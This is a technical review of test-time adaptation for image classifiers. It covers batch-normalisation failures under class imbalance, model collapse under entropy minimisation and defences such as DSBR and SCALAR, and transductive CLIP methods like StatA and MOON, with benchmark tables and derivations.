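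DART can at best restore the accuracy that batch statistics would have achieved on classes of equal size. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set without artificial damage, it raised accuracy on long-tailed data from 64.6% to 85.6%, but the unadapted network scored 88.3%. The correction also becomes hard to learn when there are many classes. For 1,000 classes W would have a million entries, so on ImageNet-C Jang and Chung keep only its diagonal and drop b. When one class made up 99.8% of the images, this version scored 8.2%, above batch statistics (3.4%) but well below stored statistics (18.1%).

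Small batches cause trouble even if the stream as a whole is balanced, because a batch of four images can't include all ten classes. On balanced CIFAR-10-C, normalising with batch statistics gave 85.2% accuracy with 200 images per batch and 71.5% with four, the latter about the same as no adaptation. DART raised accuracy on batches of four to 74.3%.

### Networks without batch normalisation

Most transformers use layer normalisation, and some convolutional networks use group normalisation. Both apply the same formula as batch normalisation but take the mean and standard deviation from a single image, so the other images in the batch have no influence. A batch of deer therefore cannot erase the deer channel. However, these networks cannot be repaired quickly with batch statistics, and DART has nothing to correct. Jang and Chung expect their method to help the few vision transformers that use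 batch normalisation, but they did not test this.

Such a network can still adapt by lowering the entropy of its predictions, as Tent does. *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared types of normalisation on ImageNet-C at the highest corruption severity, with the test images sorted by class so that each batch contained only one or a few classes.

| Network | Normalisation | No adaptation | With Tent |
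|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Batch | 18.0% | 2.1% |
| ResNet50 | Group | 30.6% | 22.0% |
| Vision transformer | Layer | 29.9% | 47.3% |

The transformer's average hides several failures. Tent raised its accuracy on foggy pictures from 47.4% to 69.3%, but lowered it on snowy ones from 15.8% to 7.7%. Batch normalisation is sometimes the better choice. When classes were equally common and the noise was heavy, Tent improved the ResNet50 with batch normalisation but made the one with group normalisation less accurate than it was without adaptation.

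Unequal classes are not the only cause of such failures. In Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, a ResNet50 with group normalisation classified 85% of tissue patches from a new hospital as normal when only half were. Entropy minimisation raised that share to 100%.

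## What happens when a model keeps updating on a skewed stream?

A network that learns from its own predictions and keeps its changes from one batch to the next can amplify an early bias until it gives every input the same label, as happened with the tissue classifier of Nielen and colleagues. If the classes are very unequal, this can happen even to a network that starts out labeling everything correctly.

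### How a bias feeds on itself

Tent takes a gradient step on each batch to lower the entropy of the predictions. With two classes, deer and boar, let l be the network's score for deer, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−l)) and a score above zero means "deer". The step pushes l by an amount proportional to

p(1 − p) · l

The push has the same sign as l, so the network becomes more confident in the label it already predicts. The push is strongest when l is about 1.5 or −1.5 and weakens for very confident predictions.

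Tent adjusts parameters shared by all photographs, so a push from one photograph also moves the scores of the others. The simplest model of this is a single offset that the network adds to every score. Each step changes the offset by the average push. Suppose that on clear photographs every deer scores 2 and every other animal scores −2.

| Batch | Deer score | Other score | Average push | Result |
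|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, half deer and half boar | 2 | −2 | 0 | No change |
| Light fog adds 1 to all scores, same mix | 3 | −1 | −0.03 | Scores return to 2 and −2 |
| Heavy fog adds 2.5, same mix | 4.5 | 0.5 | +0.08 | Everything becomes deer |
| Clear, 35 deer and 2 lynxes | 2 | −2 | +0.19 | Everything becomes deer |

In light fog, the boar lie closer to the boundary than the deer and push harder, which undoes the effect of the fog. In heavy fog, they have crossed the boundary and push in the same direction as the deer. In the last row, the photographs are clear and the labels are right, but the 35 deer outweigh the two lynxes, which eventually cross the boundary. In the one-offset model, a ratio of 1.5 to 1 is enough to cause this. Real networks have thousands of adjustable parameters and can withstand the skew much longer. Some even improve with Tent on a skewed stream, as the vision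 transformer did when the test images were sorted by class.

Hoang, Vo and Do (2024), in *R.I.P*, call a model collapsed when the share of its predictions going to some classes tends to zero even though those classes still appear in the stream. They think the model cannot recover unless someone restores its original weights. This may be because, as in the one-offset model, the push is almost zero once all scores are very high, so nothing brings them back down.

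*Tent* (2020), which introduced the method, warned that too much progress on a substitute task can hurt the real one, but argued that entropy minimisation needs no limits on its updates. Tests on longer and more skewed streams have since shown that it does need them.

Many later methods split the network into a teacher, which supplies the pseudo-labels, and a student, which learns from them. Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, distinguish hard pseudo-labels, where the student minimises −log p for the teacher's top class, from soft ones, where it minimises

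−Σₖ p_teacher(k) log p_student(k)

If teacher and student are the same network at every moment, the soft version becomes entropy minimisation. In continual adaptation the teacher usually follows the student slowly:

teacher weights ← m · teacher weights + (1 − m) · student weights

With m = 0.99, one bad update to the student changes the teacher by only 1% as much, but a bias that lasts for hundreds of batches still shifts the teacher.

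### Clusters that merge

The one-offset model does not explain why fog biases predictions towards one class. Nielen and colleagues trace the bias to the network's feature space. A trained network gathers each class in its own cluster, with fixed boundaries between them. Fog or a new scanner moves the clusters, and some slide partly across a boundary and merge with a neighbour. The network therefore over-predicts some classes before any adaptation begins. Entropy minimisation then tightens the merged cluster as if it were a single class.

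| Images | Over-predicted class | True share | Predicted share before | Predicted share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue from hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Tissue from hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-C, heavy fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

The first row resembles light fog in the one-offset model, and the other two resemble heavy fog. Nielen and colleagues suggest, as a plausible explanation, that the model may classify foggy photographs of other things as geysers because fog looks like a geyser's steam.

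Their remedy, DSBR, keeps the entropy loss but divides each image's contribution by K · P̂ₖ, where P̂ₖ is a running estimate of the share of predictions that go to the image's predicted class. At hospital 5, each patch that the network calls normal would get a weight of 0.59 and each patch it calls a tumour a weight of 3.3, so each class would supply half of the loss. In the one-offset model, this weighting cancels the push from a batch of 35 deer and two lynxes. It can't help once every lynx has crossed the boundary, because all images then carry the same weight.

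Across four medical datasets, DSBR raised balanced accuracy by an average of 4.2 points with a ResNet and 2.6 with a vision transformer, compared with 0.8 and 0.2 for Tent. On a substantial fraction of the hospital pairs, Tent's accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance level for two classes. DSBR's never did.

### Earlier defences

*Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Amar and Lindenbaum, 2026) sorts earlier defences into those that change the predictions and those that change which samples the model learns from. EATA, from *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (2022), belongs to the second group. It learns only from images that have low-entropy predictions and are not redundant with recent ones. It also penalises changes to the weights that matter most for the original data.

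LAME (2022) adjusts the predictions of a batch so that images with similar features get similar labels. Because it does not update the weights, it does not accumulate bias, but it also cannot repair the features.

DELTA (2023) keeps a running count of the pseudo-labels and gives images from frequently predicted classes less weight in the loss, much as DSBR does. *Bag of Tricks for Fully Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) compares this reweighting with SAR, which discards uncertain samples and looks for solutions that noisy updates disturb less. Both did better than Tent when class proportions were unequal, but SAR was more stable with small batches and extreme imbalance.

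ROID, the method in Universal TTA (2024), estimates the class proportions from the current batch and uses them to correct the predictions. Nielen and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-C in random order and in class-sorted order, where nearly every image in a batch belongs to the same class. The table gives accuracy under the most severe corruption.

| Method | ResNet50, random | ResNet50, sorted | Transformer, random | Transformer, sorted |
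|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.4% | 31.4% | 39.8% | 39.8% |
| ROID | 46.8% | 2.7% | 64.6% | 86.4% |
| DSBR, slow running estimate | 49.7% | 46.8% | 64.9% | 56.2% |
| DSBR, fast running estimate | 48.8% | 38.2% | 64.4% | 42.2% |

In a sorted stream, the most common prediction in a batch is probably right for all of its images. ROID's correction can use this if that prediction is usually right, but probably spreads the error to the whole batch if it is not. That would explain both the best and the worst score in the table. With one image per batch, ROID scored 0.1% on both networks, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes.

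DSBR does not use the hint, because it pushes the predicted classes towards equal proportions. The fast estimate does worse on the sorted stream, probably because its value for the current class soon becomes very high, and most of the weight then goes to the few images that the network assigns to another class.

All these defences assume that the original network learned from roughly balanced data. In *Label Shift Adapter for Test-Time Adaptation under Covariate and Label Shifts*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on data in which the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest, using a loss that compensates for the imbalance, and tested them on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Tent raised accuracy from 56.8% to 80.4% when the classes had the same size ranking in the test data as in training, with the largest 50 times the size of the smallest, but lowered it from 33.9%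 to 20.3% when the ranking was reversed.

Their adapter is a small network that changes the classifier's last layer to suit the class proportions. They train it before deployment on labelled data in the training, equal and reversed proportions. In use, the adapter takes a running average of the predictions to estimate how far the mix leans towards the classes that were common in training. Combined with a normalisation layer that tolerates unequal batches, it reached 71.6% on the reversed mix. The same layer with a marginal entropy term like TIM's reached 46.6%.

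Using the true proportions instead of the running average raised the adapter's accuracy over seven mixes only from 72.6% to 73.9%. The adapter summarises the whole mix in one number, so it should work better on a stream that keeps or reverses the training data's order of classes by frequency than on one that scrambles it. It also needs the training data and a second round of training.

### SCALAR: balancing a queue of recent predictions

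Amar and Lindenbaum's own method, SCALAR, corrects the pseudo-labels before the student learns from them. It adds a few steps to an ordinary teacher-student loop:

1. The teacher predicts the new batch, and its raw scores join a queue of the latest 1,024 predictions. The oldest scores drop out.
2. SCALAR turns the scores in the queue into probabilities and sharpens them by raising each ratio between two probabilities to the tenth power.
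3. Five rounds of Sinkhorn balancing, the rescaling that PT-MAP also uses, bring the class totals over the queue close to a target. By default the target is uniform.
4. The balanced probabilities q̃ of the current batch become training targets for the student.
5. The teacher's weights move a little towards the student's.

The student sees a distorted copy of each image and minimises

L = (1 − λ) L_consistency + λ CE(q̃, p)

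The first term rewards agreement with the teacher's original predictions, and the second rewards agreement with the balanced ones. The two terms have equal weight (λ = 0.5). Until the queue is full, SCALAR uses only the first term.

The queue is necessary because a batch of eight images cannot represent 1,000 classes. Balancing gives every class the same total, which in a queue of 1,024 images is about one image's worth. Suppose fog has led the teacher to put 25.5% of the queue, or 261 images' worth, in "geyser". The first round of balancing then divides every geyser entry by about 255, which changes the doubtful photographs first. If the teacher gives a photograph 61% for geyser and 39% for fountain, sharpening raises the odds for geyser to roughly 90 to 1, and the division then puts fountain ahead by almost three to one. If it gives 80% and 20%, the sharpened odds are about a million to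 one, so geyser stays far ahead after that round.

SCALAR balances only the training targets and does not change the predictions it reports. The extra computation is about a thousandth of one pass through the vision transformer and did not measurably slow adaptation.

### When a false target helps and when it hurts

To test SCALAR under unequal classes, Amar and Lindenbaum built a stream from ImageNet-C with 15 kinds of damage in turn. For each kind, a different 50 classes had 100 images each and the other 950 had one each, so the 50 common classes made up 84% of the images. The table gives the error over the stream and, in brackets, the error on undamaged images afterwards, averaged over three runs. "True target" means that SCALAR received the actual class proportions for each kind of damage.

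| Speed of the updates | Without SCALAR | Uniform target | True target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 86.8% (76.4%) | 48.1% (21.1%) | 46.1% (22.2%) |
| Medium | 48.3% (25.2%) | 42.9% (18.2%) | 42.5% (17.7%) |
| Slow | 47.5% (17.4%) | 49.1% (17.3%) | 48.2% (17.1%) |

With fast updates, the network without SCALAR collapsed in two of the three runs, meaning its error on undamaged images ended above 95%. It never collapsed with SCALAR, even when the target was false. The version that sharpened the pseudo-labels without balancing them also collapsed in two of three runs. With slow updates, the uniform target raised the error by 1.6 points. The true target raised it by 0.7, which is within the variation between runs.

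The uniform target is far from this stream's class proportions. A method that had to predict every class equally often could get at most 21% of the stream right. SCALAR reached 51.9% with fast updates because its target only influences what the student learns, and the student also learns from the unbalanced predictions.

The effective number of predicted classes, exp(H(p̂)), helps to explain why the same false target can help or harm. It is 1,000 if the predictions spread evenly over all classes, 1 if they all go to one class, and about 124 for the true proportions of this stream. A uniform target always pulls it towards 1,000. That is the right direction for a collapsing network whose predictions cover far fewer than 124 effective classes, but it leads a stable network away from the true proportions if its predictions are already about as concentrated as the stream.

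On the figures above, a uniform target worsens the result by 1.6 points if adaptation would have been stable and improves it by 38.7 points if it would have been unstable. If those were the only two cases, using the target would be better on average whenever the chance of instability exceeded about 4%. Very slow updates avoid instability without a target, but they give up part of the benefit. The best result without SCALAR is 47.5%, compared with 42.9% for a uniform target at medium speed.

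How often users would encounter instability depends on the method. In the teacher-student test, the fast setting uses the same learning rate as the standard balanced benchmark. Amar and Lindenbaum had to raise Tent's learning rate to 320 times its best value before it collapsed in all three runs. At that rate, SCALAR reduced Tent's error from 88.3% to 67.4%, but at the best rate it reduced the error only from 67.5% to 66.5%.

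EATA selects which samples it learns from, but it also collapsed under aggressive settings, in four of eight runs on a stream whose imbalance varied. SCALAR prevented all four collapses. Amar and Lindenbaum had switched off EATA's penalty on weight changes in all these tests, so the complete method might have been more stable.

A uniform target does more harm when most classes never appear. In another test, the stream contained only 50 classes, and the network went through it five times. The table gives the error in the first and fifth passes, averaged over two runs.

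| Updates | EATA | With uniform target | With true target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, first pass | 51.2% | 51.6% | 51.8% |
| Cautious, fifth pass | 44.2% | 48.7% | 42.6% |
| Aggressive, first pass | 70.7% | 50.0% | 54.6% |
| Aggressive, fifth pass | 76.9% | 52.9% | 37.3% |

With cautious updates, EATA gradually specialised in the 50 classes. The uniform target limited this because it kept assigning 95% of the training signal to absent classes. With aggressive updates, EATA collapsed in one of the two runs, and the uniform target prevented this but allowed no improvement. The true target with aggressive updates gave the lowest error of all. Amar and Lindenbaum do not settle how to choose a better target without knowing the proportions. Estimating it from the network's own recent predictions would bring back the feedback loop, since a collapsing network would produce a collapsed target.

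### Collapse or a skewed stream?

If 90% of a classifier's predictions are "deer", the predictions alone don't show whether the model has collapsed or the stream really is mostly deer. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) works around this by measuring how concentrated the predictions are and restoring earlier weights when the concentration rises well above its running average. A stream that has always been skewed doesn't trigger a reset because its average is already high. A sudden influx of deer might, but the paper reports that resets help adaptation even when the model has not collapsed.

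Hoang and colleagues published an attack that works partly by skewing the class mix. The attacker sends batches of 64 unaltered images, all from one class and all already misclassified by the network. Many adaptation methods also train on randomly altered copies of each image, which spread the wrong label further into the region of the attacked class. Averaged over 500 such batches, the attack raised the error of ROID on damaged CIFAR-10 images from 28.4% to 37.2%, and that of PeTTA, another recent method, from 33.9% to 47.0%. On ImageNet-C the errors rose by at most a tenth. Slower teacher updates and penalties for moving away from the original weights reduced the damage but did not prevent it. Monitoring the predicted class proportions might detect such an attack, but *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) describes a different one that keeps those proportions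 looking normal.

### Using the order of the images

The order of a stream can also be a source of information. Kim, Schlesinger and colleagues (2026), in *Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation*, leave the network's weights unchanged and learn how often one class follows another. Their method, OATTA, keeps a table A in which the entry Aⱼₖ is the estimated chance that an image of class k comes after one of class j. The table and the corrected prediction for the previous image give an expected share eₖ for each class. The network's probability pₖ for the new image then becomes

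p′ₖ ∝ (pₖ/ρₖ) · eₖ

where ρₖ is the share of class k in the training data. Suppose the last photograph showed a deer, and deer follow deer 80% of the time while each other species follows 5% of the time. If the training classes were equal and the network is undecided between deer and fox, the corrected chance of a deer is 94%. OATTA updates the table from the network's original predictions, so its own corrections do not feed back into the table.

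The formula requires the training proportions, which users often don't know. Kim and colleagues therefore compared dividing by the true training proportions with dividing by equal ones, which is equivalent to not dividing. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 after removing 90% of the images from five of the ten classes. The same class tended to repeat in the streams, and in some streams this tendency weakened halfway through.

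| Test stream | No correction | Dividing by training shares | Dividing by equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal classes, steady pattern | 62.30% | 64.85% | 63.50% |
| Nearly equal classes, pattern changes | 63.15% | 64.90% | 64.15% |
| Same imbalance as in training, steady pattern | 73.55% | 74.50% | 75.25% |
| Same imbalance as in training, pattern changes | 73.50% | 74.00% | 74.45% |

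Dividing by the training shares works better if the class proportions have changed, and dividing by equal shares works better if they have not. By Bayes' rule, the training shares would be right in both cases if the expected shares were exact, but OATTA has to learn the expected shares from imperfect predictions. Dividing by the training shares removes the advantage of the common classes, and the table probably restores only part of it. The two choices differ by less than 1.5 points on every stream, and both beat the uncorrected network.

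On camera-trap photographs, OATTA raised a ResNet50's accuracy by 1.8 points from 54.3%. On artificial streams where each image had a 98% chance of repeating the last class, the average gain was 12.2 points. On streams in random order, accuracy fell by 3.9 points because OATTA learned patterns in the order that did not exist. An optional check compares how well the order predicts each new label with how well the overall class frequencies do. It cut the loss on random streams to 0.15 points, but also halved the gain on the most repetitive ones. OATTA also needs a reasonably good original network. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, it helped only when that network's accuracy was above about 48%.

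## How do vision-language classifiers cope when most classes are absent?

A user with no labelled images can sort photographs with CLIP by using the text vectors of the class names as prototypes, which is called zero-shot classification. Adding a class takes one more line of text, so users who don't know what a batch contains tend to list every class it might contain.

Suppose the ecologist gives CLIP the names of 200 mammals for her 75 photographs, which show five species. The other 195 have a share of zero, so the class proportions become much more uneven, although the photographs are the same. The KL divergence between the true proportions and equal ones rises from 0.31 to 4.0. A method with equal quotas would allot each mammal 0.375 of a photograph and could label at most 2.5% of the batch correctly. A small batch has this problem even if it comes from a balanced collection, because 64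 images can't show more than 64 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet.

CLIP's direct labels suffer less, but its probabilities spread to absent classes. Suppose a photograph's cosine similarity is 0.28 with the right species and 0.21 with every other. CLIP divides these similarities by a temperature of about 0.01, which makes the right species about 1,100 times as probable as any other. The right species gets 99.6% of the probability when the list has five names, but 85% when it has 200, because the 199 small probabilities add up. If all 75 photographs in a batch are like this, every label is right, yet probability equivalent to about 11 photographs goes to species that are not in the batch. Methods that use the whole batch start from these probabilities.

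### Batches with few effective classes

To measure how much absent classes reduce accuracy, Zanella and colleagues used 11 datasets, whose class lists range from 10 types of land in satellite images to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. For each task they picked a number of effective classes (those present in the batch) within a given range, chose that many classes at random, and drew a batch of 64 or 1,000 images from them. They averaged each result over 1,000 tasks, and also ran every method once on each complete test set. Plain CLIP labels each image on its own, so its average accuracy is 65.2% in every setting.

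They compared three older transductive methods with their own, StatA:

- ZLaP links similar images in a graph and lets labels spread along the links.
- TransCLIP models each class as a bell-shaped cloud of feature vectors. It also encourages similar images to take the same label, and penalises labels that stray from CLIP's original predictions.
- EM-Dirichlet works with the list of class probabilities that CLIP gives each image, and describes each class by a Dirichlet distribution over such lists. Like PADDLE, it has a description-length penalty that favours using few classes.

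| Batch | Classes present | ZLaP | TransCLIP | EM-Dirichlet | StatA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1–4 | 27.5% | 38.9% | 68.5% | 70.4% |
| 64 | 2–10 | 35.2% | 40.4% | 70.3% | 69.3% |
| 64 | 5–25 | 44.7% | 42.7% | 67.5% | 67.4% |
| 1,000 | 5–25 | 41.5% | 56.5% | 64.4% | 69.7% |
| 1,000 | 25–50 | 52.2% | 62.0% | 45.3% | 69.8% |
| 1,000 | 50–100 | 58.4% | 64.4% | 33.6% | 69.0% |
| Full test set | All | 66.4% | 70.3% | 29.5% | 69.9% |

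Each older method beats plain CLIP only near the conditions it was designed for. Zanella and colleagues designed TransCLIP for whole datasets, where it is the best of the four. EM-Dirichlet's original tests used batches of 75 with 3 to 10 classes, and it does best on batches of 64 with 2 to 10 classes. Its bias toward few classes greatly lowers its accuracy on full test sets. On SUN397, which has 397 scene classes, it scores 0.7%, while CLIP scores 62.5%. Its average would probably be even lower without ImageNet, where its reported score is exactly the same as CLIP's, 66.6%. That score is hard to reconcile with the 10.8% it scored on ImageNet batches with 50 to 100 classes.

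StatA gains between 2.2 and 5.1 points over CLIP in every row, but it is not always the best method when few classes are present. In batches of 64, EM-Dirichlet beats it by 6 to 11 points on the two datasets with the most classes, ImageNet and SUN397. StatA makes up the difference on datasets with fewer classes, such as EuroSAT with its ten land types, where it leads by 6 to 10 points. A user with 1,000 candidate classes who is sure that only a handful appear in each batch would do better with a method that assumes few classes.

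MTA, a simpler alternative, ignores the batch and pools evidence from many altered copies of each image. Its accuracy averages 66.6% regardless of how many classes are present. With 5 to 25 classes in a batch of 64 images, StatA is only 0.8 points more accurate.

These tests vary which classes are present but barely vary how common those classes are relative to each other. Once the classes are chosen, the batch follows their proportions in the dataset, and most of these datasets have classes of similar size. No setting deliberately produces an imbalanced batch, such as one with 35 deer and 2 lynxes.

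### How an absent class drifts into the batch

TransCLIP's loss is largest where the list is longest. With 1 to 4 classes per batch, it falls from 66.6% to 21.6% on ImageNet but only from 48.3% to 45.1% on EuroSAT. The likely reason lies in the way it recomputes class means:

vₖ = Σᵢ zᵢₖ fᵢ / Σᵢ zᵢₖ

Here fᵢ is the feature vector of image i and zᵢₖ is the degree to which the method assigns it to class k. Suppose "wolverine" is on the ecologist's list but absent from her batch. In the example above, its probability is about 0.08% for each photograph, so its total weight is only 0.06 of a photograph. Because the formula divides by that total, the new wolverine mean is still an average of her photographs, weighted towards those that look most like a wolverine. The same happens to all 195 absent species. Their means move away from the text vectors and towards the features of deer and boar photographs,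 so these species compete with the ones present in the next round of labelling.

In PADDLE's loop, an absent class loses its influence because its estimated share shrinks towards zero. TransCLIP does not estimate class shares, and its likelihood has the usual bias towards clusters of equal size, so nothing removes the influence of absent classes. TransCLIP's penalty for straying from CLIP's predictions reduces this problem but evidently does not prevent it.

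### StatA: tying each class to its name

StatA keeps TransCLIP's other terms and adds an anchor based on each class's text vector tₖ, which gives an estimate of the class's position before the batch is examined. StatA represents this estimate as a second, fixed cloud around tₖ and adds a penalty for moving the current cloud away from it. The penalty is the KL divergence from the fixed cloud to the current one. If both clouds have the same spread, the divergence is half the squared distance between their centres, with distance measured in units of the spread.

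The part of the loss that depends on the class mean μₖ is then

Σᵢ zᵢₖ · ½‖fᵢ − μₖ‖² + anchor weight · ½‖tₖ − μₖ‖²

Without the last term this is the k-means cost. The loss is smallest where its slope is zero:

Σᵢ zᵢₖ (fᵢ − μₖ) + anchor weight · (tₖ − μₖ) = 0

Let nₖ = Σᵢ zᵢₖ be the number of images in the class. The first sum equals nₖ(vₖ − μₖ), and solving for the mean gives

μₖ = (nₖ vₖ + anchor weight · tₖ) / (nₖ + anchor weight)

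The new mean is a weighted average of the batch mean, with weight nₖ/(nₖ + anchor weight), and the text vector. The anchor has the same effect as adding images exactly at the text vector, and the anchor weight is the number of images added. Zanella and colleagues set this weight to 1 in all their main experiments, which is equivalent to one extra image per class.

| Images assigned to the class | Distance moved from the text vector to the batch mean |
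|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 35 | 97% |

The mean of a class with no assigned images stays at its anchor, while that of a class with nine moves nine tenths of the way from the anchor to the average of those images. In the camera-trap example, the photographs would almost entirely determine the mean for deer. The complete EuroSAT test set has about 810 images per class, so the anchor has practically no effect on the means. This fits with StatA and TransCLIP scoring nearly the same there (67.3% and 66.1%).

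The spread of each class is a similar mixture, plus a term for the distance between the mean and the anchor. The anchor keeps the spread above zero, which matters for small classes. Without it, a class with only one photograph would have its mean at that photograph, a spread of zero, and an infinite likelihood at that point.

When nₖ is summed from probabilities, an absent class's count grows with the size of the batch. The wolverine's count is 0.06 in a batch of 75 photographs, so the class moves 5% of the way. In a batch of 1,000 similar photographs, the count reaches 0.77 and the class moves 44% of the way. StatA therefore counts each image only towards its most likely class, which returns the wolverine's count to zero. On ImageNet batches of 1,000 images, this rule raised accuracy from 70.3% to 71.3% when the batch contained five classes, but lowered it from 72.8% to 71.4% when it contained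 100.

Because StatA shares so much with TransCLIP, and Zanella and colleagues started both methods from the text vectors, comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of the anchor. StatA scores 0.4 points lower than TransCLIP on full test sets but 31.5 points higher when a batch of 64 contains 1 to 4 classes. For 50,000 ImageNet images, StatA adds only 15 seconds to the roughly five minutes that CLIP takes.

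The mixture depends on the number of images only because the penalty and the likelihood compete. Baklouti, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) use a different anchor for labelled images in *PRiSM*. Their loss pulls each prototype towards both the one produced by an existing few-shot method and the mean of the class's labelled images, in a fixed ratio. It also pushes the prototypes of different classes apart. Without this term, every prototype would move the same fraction of the way from the existing prototype to the mean, whether its class had one labelled image or sixteen. They developed the method because leading few-shot methods for CLIP lost much of their accuracy when the labelled set was uneven or incomplete, and the drop grew with the number of labelled images.

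### When the text vector is a poor guide

An anchor is limited by how well CLIP understands the class names. Before adaptation, CLIP scores 48.3% on EuroSAT, its third-lowest accuracy across the 11 datasets. With batches of 64 and 5 to 25 classes requested, which in practice means all ten types of land, StatA lowers accuracy to 45.0%, while TransCLIP raises it to 58.2%. A plausible explanation is that CLIP rarely predicts some of the ten classes. Their counts would then stay low, keeping them near text vectors that describe the images badly, so their images would keep being assigned to neighbouring classes.

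The best anchor weight also depends on how many classes the batch contains. On ImageNet, raising the weight improved accuracy by about 10 points when a batch of 64 contained at most five classes. When more classes are present, lower weights sometimes do better, for instance on car models and textures. Zanella and colleagues kept the weight at 1 because choosing the best value requires knowing the number of classes in the batch.

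### MOON: a different anchor weight for each class

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model with Dynamic Shrinkage for Realistic Test-Time Transduction*, proved that StatA's mixture does not depend on bell-shaped clouds. It holds for every regular exponential family, a large group of distributions that includes the bell curve, the coin toss and the Dirichlet distribution. Their densities have the form

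p(x) = h(x) exp(η · T(x) − A(η))

where T(x) is the quantity that the model averages and η is the parameter to fit. Let Sₖ = Σᵢ zᵢₖ T(xᵢ) be the sum of that quantity over the images in the class, and mₖ its average under the anchor. For these families, the KL divergence from the anchor to the model has the same form as the likelihood, so the two add up to

−(Sₖ + anchor weight · mₖ) · η + (nₖ + anchor weight) · A(η)

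The slope of A at η is the model's own average of T. Setting the slope of the whole expression to zero therefore gives

model average of T = (Sₖ + anchor weight · mₖ) / (nₖ + anchor weight)

Suppose a class is described only by the chance that a photograph shows antlers. If prior knowledge sets the anchor at 80%, the anchor weight is 1, and three of the nine photographs assigned to the class show antlers, the estimate is (3 + 0.8)/10, or 38%. In general, an absent class with no assigned images stays at its anchor, and a rare class with nₖ assigned images moves at most nₖ/(nₖ + anchor weight) of the way to its batch average.

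That guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a class can be absent and still have an image. If one blurred deer gets the label "wolverine", StatA moves the wolverine mean halfway to that deer. MOON, the method that Huang, Liu and colleagues built on the theorem, tries to prevent this with two weights that it calculates from the predictions. Each image counts towards the class statistics with the weight

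1 − H(pᵢ)/log K

so a certain prediction counts fully and an even split over all classes counts for nothing. Each class gets its own anchor weight, 1/cₖ, where

cₖ = √(average of pᵢₖ over the batch × highest pᵢₖ in the batch)

and pᵢₖ is CLIP's original probability. The average alone would treat a rare class much like an absent one, and the highest value alone would trust any class with a single confident mistake.

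Suppose that CLIP assigns 90% probability to the right species for every deer and lynx photograph in the camera-trap batch except one blurred deer, for which it assigns 60% to "wolverine". If we ignore the image weights and the leaked probabilities, the two methods treat the classes as follows.

| Class | Images assigned | Moved by StatA | MOON's anchor weight | Moved by MOON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
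| Deer | 35 | 97% | 1.6 | 96% |
| Lynx | 2 | 67% | 6.8 | 23% |
| Wolverine (absent) | 1, by mistake | 50% | 14 | 6% |

The stray photograph has little effect on MOON, but MOON also learns much less about the lynx. This tradeoff is reasonable if "a photo of a lynx" is already a good description.

The table below compares the two methods on average and on ImageNet, where plain CLIP scores 65.2% and 66.6%.

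| Batch | Classes present | StatA, 11 datasets | MOON, 11 datasets | StatA, ImageNet | MOON, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1–4 | 70.4% | 74.6% | 72.9% | 82.8% |
| 64 | 5–25 | 67.4% | 69.4% | 70.7% | 79.5% |
| 1,000 | 5–25 | 69.7% | 72.9% | 70.8% | 81.6% |
| 1,000 | 50–100 | 69.0% | 69.2% | 71.8% | 80.4% |

Across six batch settings and four kinds of stream, MOON gains 13.2 points over CLIP on ImageNet. Most of the other datasets have far fewer classes, and there the advantage shrinks or disappears as the batch includes most of them. With 50 to 100 classes present, MOON scores below StatA on aircraft, satellite images, pets, flowers, textures and human actions, but it still leads by 0.2 points on average because of ImageNet and SUN397. Like StatA, it does poorly on EuroSAT, scoring 42.9% when a batch of 64 contains all ten classes.

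Nearly all of the improvement comes from the anchor weights for classes. In batches of 64, removing them lowers the average from 72.4% to 69.0%, while removing the image weights lowers it by only 0.1 points. In batches of 1,000, the image weights add 0.7 points. Their effect may be small partly because their formula divides by log K. With 1,000 classes, if CLIP gives each of two animals a probability of 0.5, the photograph still has a weight of 0.90, so the weights hardly filter out the doubtful images that matter most.

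MOON also replaces the bell-shaped clouds with von Mises-Fisher distributions, which suit vectors of length 1 and describe the spread of a class with a single number. This makes MOON faster, at 0.03 seconds for a batch of 1,000 compared with 0.31 for StatA, but adds little accuracy. A version of MOON with bell-shaped clouds scores within a point of the original, and StatA becomes slightly less accurate with the new distribution.

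MOON has no settings to tune for a new task. But Huang and colleagues compared candidate formulas for cₖ on the same 11 datasets they used for the main results, so a user with other data might see a somewhat smaller gain. The choice among averages changes the scores by less than a point. MOON also improves newer models, raising the ImageNet score of SigLIP, a successor to CLIP, from 82.3% to 91.3%.

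### Streams that stay on one class

Photographs from a camera trap or frames of a video arrive in runs of the same class, so a batch may contain few classes even if the stream contains them all. Zanella and colleagues simulated this by dividing streams into time slots and using a Dirichlet distribution to spread the images of each class over the slots. With a concentration of 0.1 the stream is only mildly ordered, and at lower values each class appears in fewer slots. In the most extreme stream, all images of one class appear before the next class begins. The table gives the average over the 11 datasets with batches of 128.

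| Method | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | One class after another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 65.2% | 65.2% | 65.2% | 65.2% |
| Tent | 65.8% | 65.5% | 65.3% | 64.5% |
| TDA | 67.7% | 67.1% | 66.8% | 66.6% |
| StatA | 67.0% | 68.9% | 69.5% | 69.1% |
| MOON | 66.5% | 71.8% | 73.4% | 73.9% |

TDA keeps a small memory of images it classified confidently for each class it has seen, and compares new images with them. It is the best of these methods when the stream is only mildly ordered, probably because its memory then fills evenly. StatA handles each batch independently, so it handles an ordered stream as a series of batches with few classes, and it improves as the order becomes stronger.

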